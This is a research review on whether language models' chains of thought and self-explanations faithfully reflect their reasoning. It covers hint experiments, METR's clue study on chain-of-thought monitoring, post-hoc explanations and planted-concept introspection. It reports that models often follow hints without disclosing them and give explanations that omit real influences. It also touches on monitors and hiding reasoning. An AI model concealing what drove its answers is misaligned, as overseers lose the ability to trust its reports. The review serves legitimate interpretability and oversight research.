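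Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered yes both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, so at least one of the two chains of thought supported a false answer. *Would this change your answer?* looks for further cases by changing a prompt and checking whether the model's choice changes. In one example, the chain of thought gave the popularity of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* as the reason for choosing it. The same method also found choices that nobody could have predicted from the chain of thought, even though it gave no false reason.

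### Hints that act through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objected that hint experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were given more computation, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

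Zaman and Srivastava also estimated how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the chain of thought, and found that a hint could affect the answer this way without being mentioned. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write down three arguments for A and none for C, and then to choose A because of those arguments. The arguments would have contributed to the answer, as comparing the knit may have contributed to the shopper's choice. But someone checking the model for bias would want to know why all the arguments favored A, and could not learn that from the chain of thought.

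How often a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is correct. *Lie to Me* describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model given a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, and may then write out only that argument. Omitting the hint in this case is less worrying than inventing an argument for a wrong answer, although the hint may have prompted both arguments.

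### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use the hint "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, so it is not very surprising that models often don't mention the hint. A plan to sabotage a project would take many more steps, and a model might be unable to carry them out without a chain of thought. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether reasoning becomes more informative when a model needs it for the task.

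METR's study began with hard mathematics problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen 3 had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so a model that got one right after receiving a clue must have used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, with a remark that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution gives the answer to the mathematics problem. A model had to work out that 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. To find out which clues required a chain of thought, METR also had the models try to solve each clue without one.

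Models produced 21,272 correct or attempted solutions with clues that they could not use without written reasoning. Only three of these plausibly neither showed the model's steps nor mentioned the clue. This is impressive, but it depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. A model that wrote out the calculation from the clue and gave a false source for it would have passed. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The experiment is better evidence that models wrote down the steps they needed than that they were open about where those steps came from.

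The reasoning was still enough to detect nearly all the solutions that relied on a clue. METR gave another model each problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. The model flagged 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a clue and 3.8% of the genuine ones. If only one solution in a hundred relied on a clue, about four out of five flagged solutions would be genuine, so a person would still have to check them.

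The models had usually ignored the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them pay attention. This prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR raised this concern itself and tried other prompts in a modest effort to make the models hide their reasoning, but the results did not change.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar pattern in newer models. All of them chose an option more often when a simple hint pointed to it, and they often did not disclose that they had followed the hint. GPT-OSS-120B chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 3 percentage points more often than it chose that option when given no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points. Complex hints barely increased how often models chose the hinted option. This is reassuring in one sense, but it also means that the test provided few cases of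 models using a complex hint, whether or not they disclosed it.

A further experiment in the same post found that whether a model needs written reasoning depends on both the model and the task. It also found that models sometimes mention a hint even when they could use it without writing about it. If more capable models can do more without writing, their chains of thought will become less informative on tasks where older models had to write out their steps.

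People on both sides of this debate see some value in reading a model's chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that nobody should rely on one as an explanation without further checks. But they still recommend using chains of thought for monitoring. METR suggests treating them as a scratchpad instead of a narrative, and a scratchpad can be worth reading even if it omits things. A chain of thought can also include steps that don't affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

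### Explanations after the answer

When a model answers without a chain of thought, it leaves no written steps to check. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the sum, and another determined its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

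The model gave the explanation that almost anyone would give for someone else's addition, which is what Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict of a person. Its training text contained many descriptions of the school method but none of the method it had developed. The model may also have answered a slightly different question, since people often ask "How did you get that?" when they want to be shown how the sum works.

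Šekrst and Geld point out that the record of the model's internal steps comes from a substitute network, which researchers build from more readable parts and train to imitate the original. The substitute's steps may therefore differ from the original's. Changing the readable parts and observing the original model's answers, as in the Dallas experiment, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

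Hint experiments can also test explanations that models give after answering. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small models 2,116 questions, each with a sentence saying that an expert in the field had chosen a particular wrong option. Three of the models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. The models then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because". These three credited the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations. The explanations stopped after a few dozen words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often, but the cutoff alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

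Eftekharizadeh argues that the omission of the expert's opinion is consistent with two accounts. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the opinion at all, and may instead produce a made-up justification based on the answer. Or it may use the opinion without mentioning it, for example by choosing arguments that an expert might give. Reading the explanations cannot distinguish these accounts, so the next step was to look inside the models.

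There, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that very accurately predicted which option the expert had chosen. In the model where altering this pattern had the largest effect, the alteration changed the model's predictions for the next word of the explanation more than a random alteration did. That would normally count as evidence that the explanation depended on the hint. But Eftekharizadeh then fitted another pattern in the same way with scrambled labels, so that it contained no information about the expert's choice, and altering it produced an effect 61% to 76% as large.

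Another test copied activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining. This changed the explanation by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt with the original hint and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt with a different hint. Nearly all of the change was therefore unrelated to which option the expert had named. A fourth, smaller model passed one of the tests, but that test compared alterations of unequal size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has yet established whether the explanations draw on the hint. Even if they do, a user who reads them will not learn about the hint.

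Models can also explain their mistakes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness with the writers' ages, which were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used a form of the word "stereotype." But it had matched only 23% of the answers correctly, worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5, which matched 94% correctly, used the word much less.

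The results don't quite support Lee's conclusion that such explanations are better seen as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. DeepSeek V4 probably had relied on a stereotype about formal writing, in which case its account of the error was true, just as a bad dealer can correctly say that he prices everything by the maker's stamp. A model that makes more mistakes also has more mistakes to admit. The study does show that an articulate account of an error is no sign of good judgment, but three texts are too few to show how often a model gives such an account and still judges poorly.

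A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and other models a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with a model's answer. The people and other models then predicted the first model's answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two predicting models and by about 15 for the stronger. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as chains of thought did.

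Some of the gain may have come from the predicting models guessing more often, since they had the option of making no prediction. The models that wrote the explanations (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) are also old. More importantly, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a model writes that cheetahs reach 70 miles an hour, a reader learns a fact that the model is likely to use again, whether or not the model used it for the first answer. That makes explanations worth reading, but it would not help anyone predict what the model will do when the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the explanation leaves out.

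### Reports on planted states

Researchers also ask models to report their states, not just their reasons. Szeider had four models attempt an impossible task in which a system rejected every piece of data they submitted, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models had to rate how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after they used it, and by much less after they used a tool with a neutral description. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such language.

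The description also told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. This cannot explain why ratings were also lower over whole sessions when the tool was available. Szeider does not claim that the models felt anything. The ratings followed the wording of a tool more than progress on the task, so they would be a poor guide to whether the work was going well.

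However, nobody knows what rating would have been correct. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by planting states whose content he knew. He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as volcanoes, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The text never mentioned the concept, so someone reading it could not guess the answer. In some situations, models noticed the planted concept and named it correctly. The most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best, but even they were very unreliable.

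Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because planting "volcano" makes a model more likely to write "volcano" in any context. Stronger evidence would be a model that reports a planted thought only when there is one. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. The ability came mainly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Models seem to have internal components that promote "no" as the default answer when asked about a planted thought, and a planted concept can activate other components that turn them off.

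A mechanism like this could detect that something is odd without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that the models often detected that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple." Singh and colleagues' finding that models mistook unusual prompts for tampering is also consistent with such a mechanism.

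A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept, but its activations contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how introspection in AI models works, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts had been planted rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of about 3.2 (log₂ 9).

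Training can improve such reports, as it did for decision weights. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) that learned to detect planted concepts and could then name some it had not been trained on. But a planted concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model that can detect one may still be unable to report the steps behind an ordinary answer. A useful next test would be to train a model this way and then ask it how it added 36 and 59.
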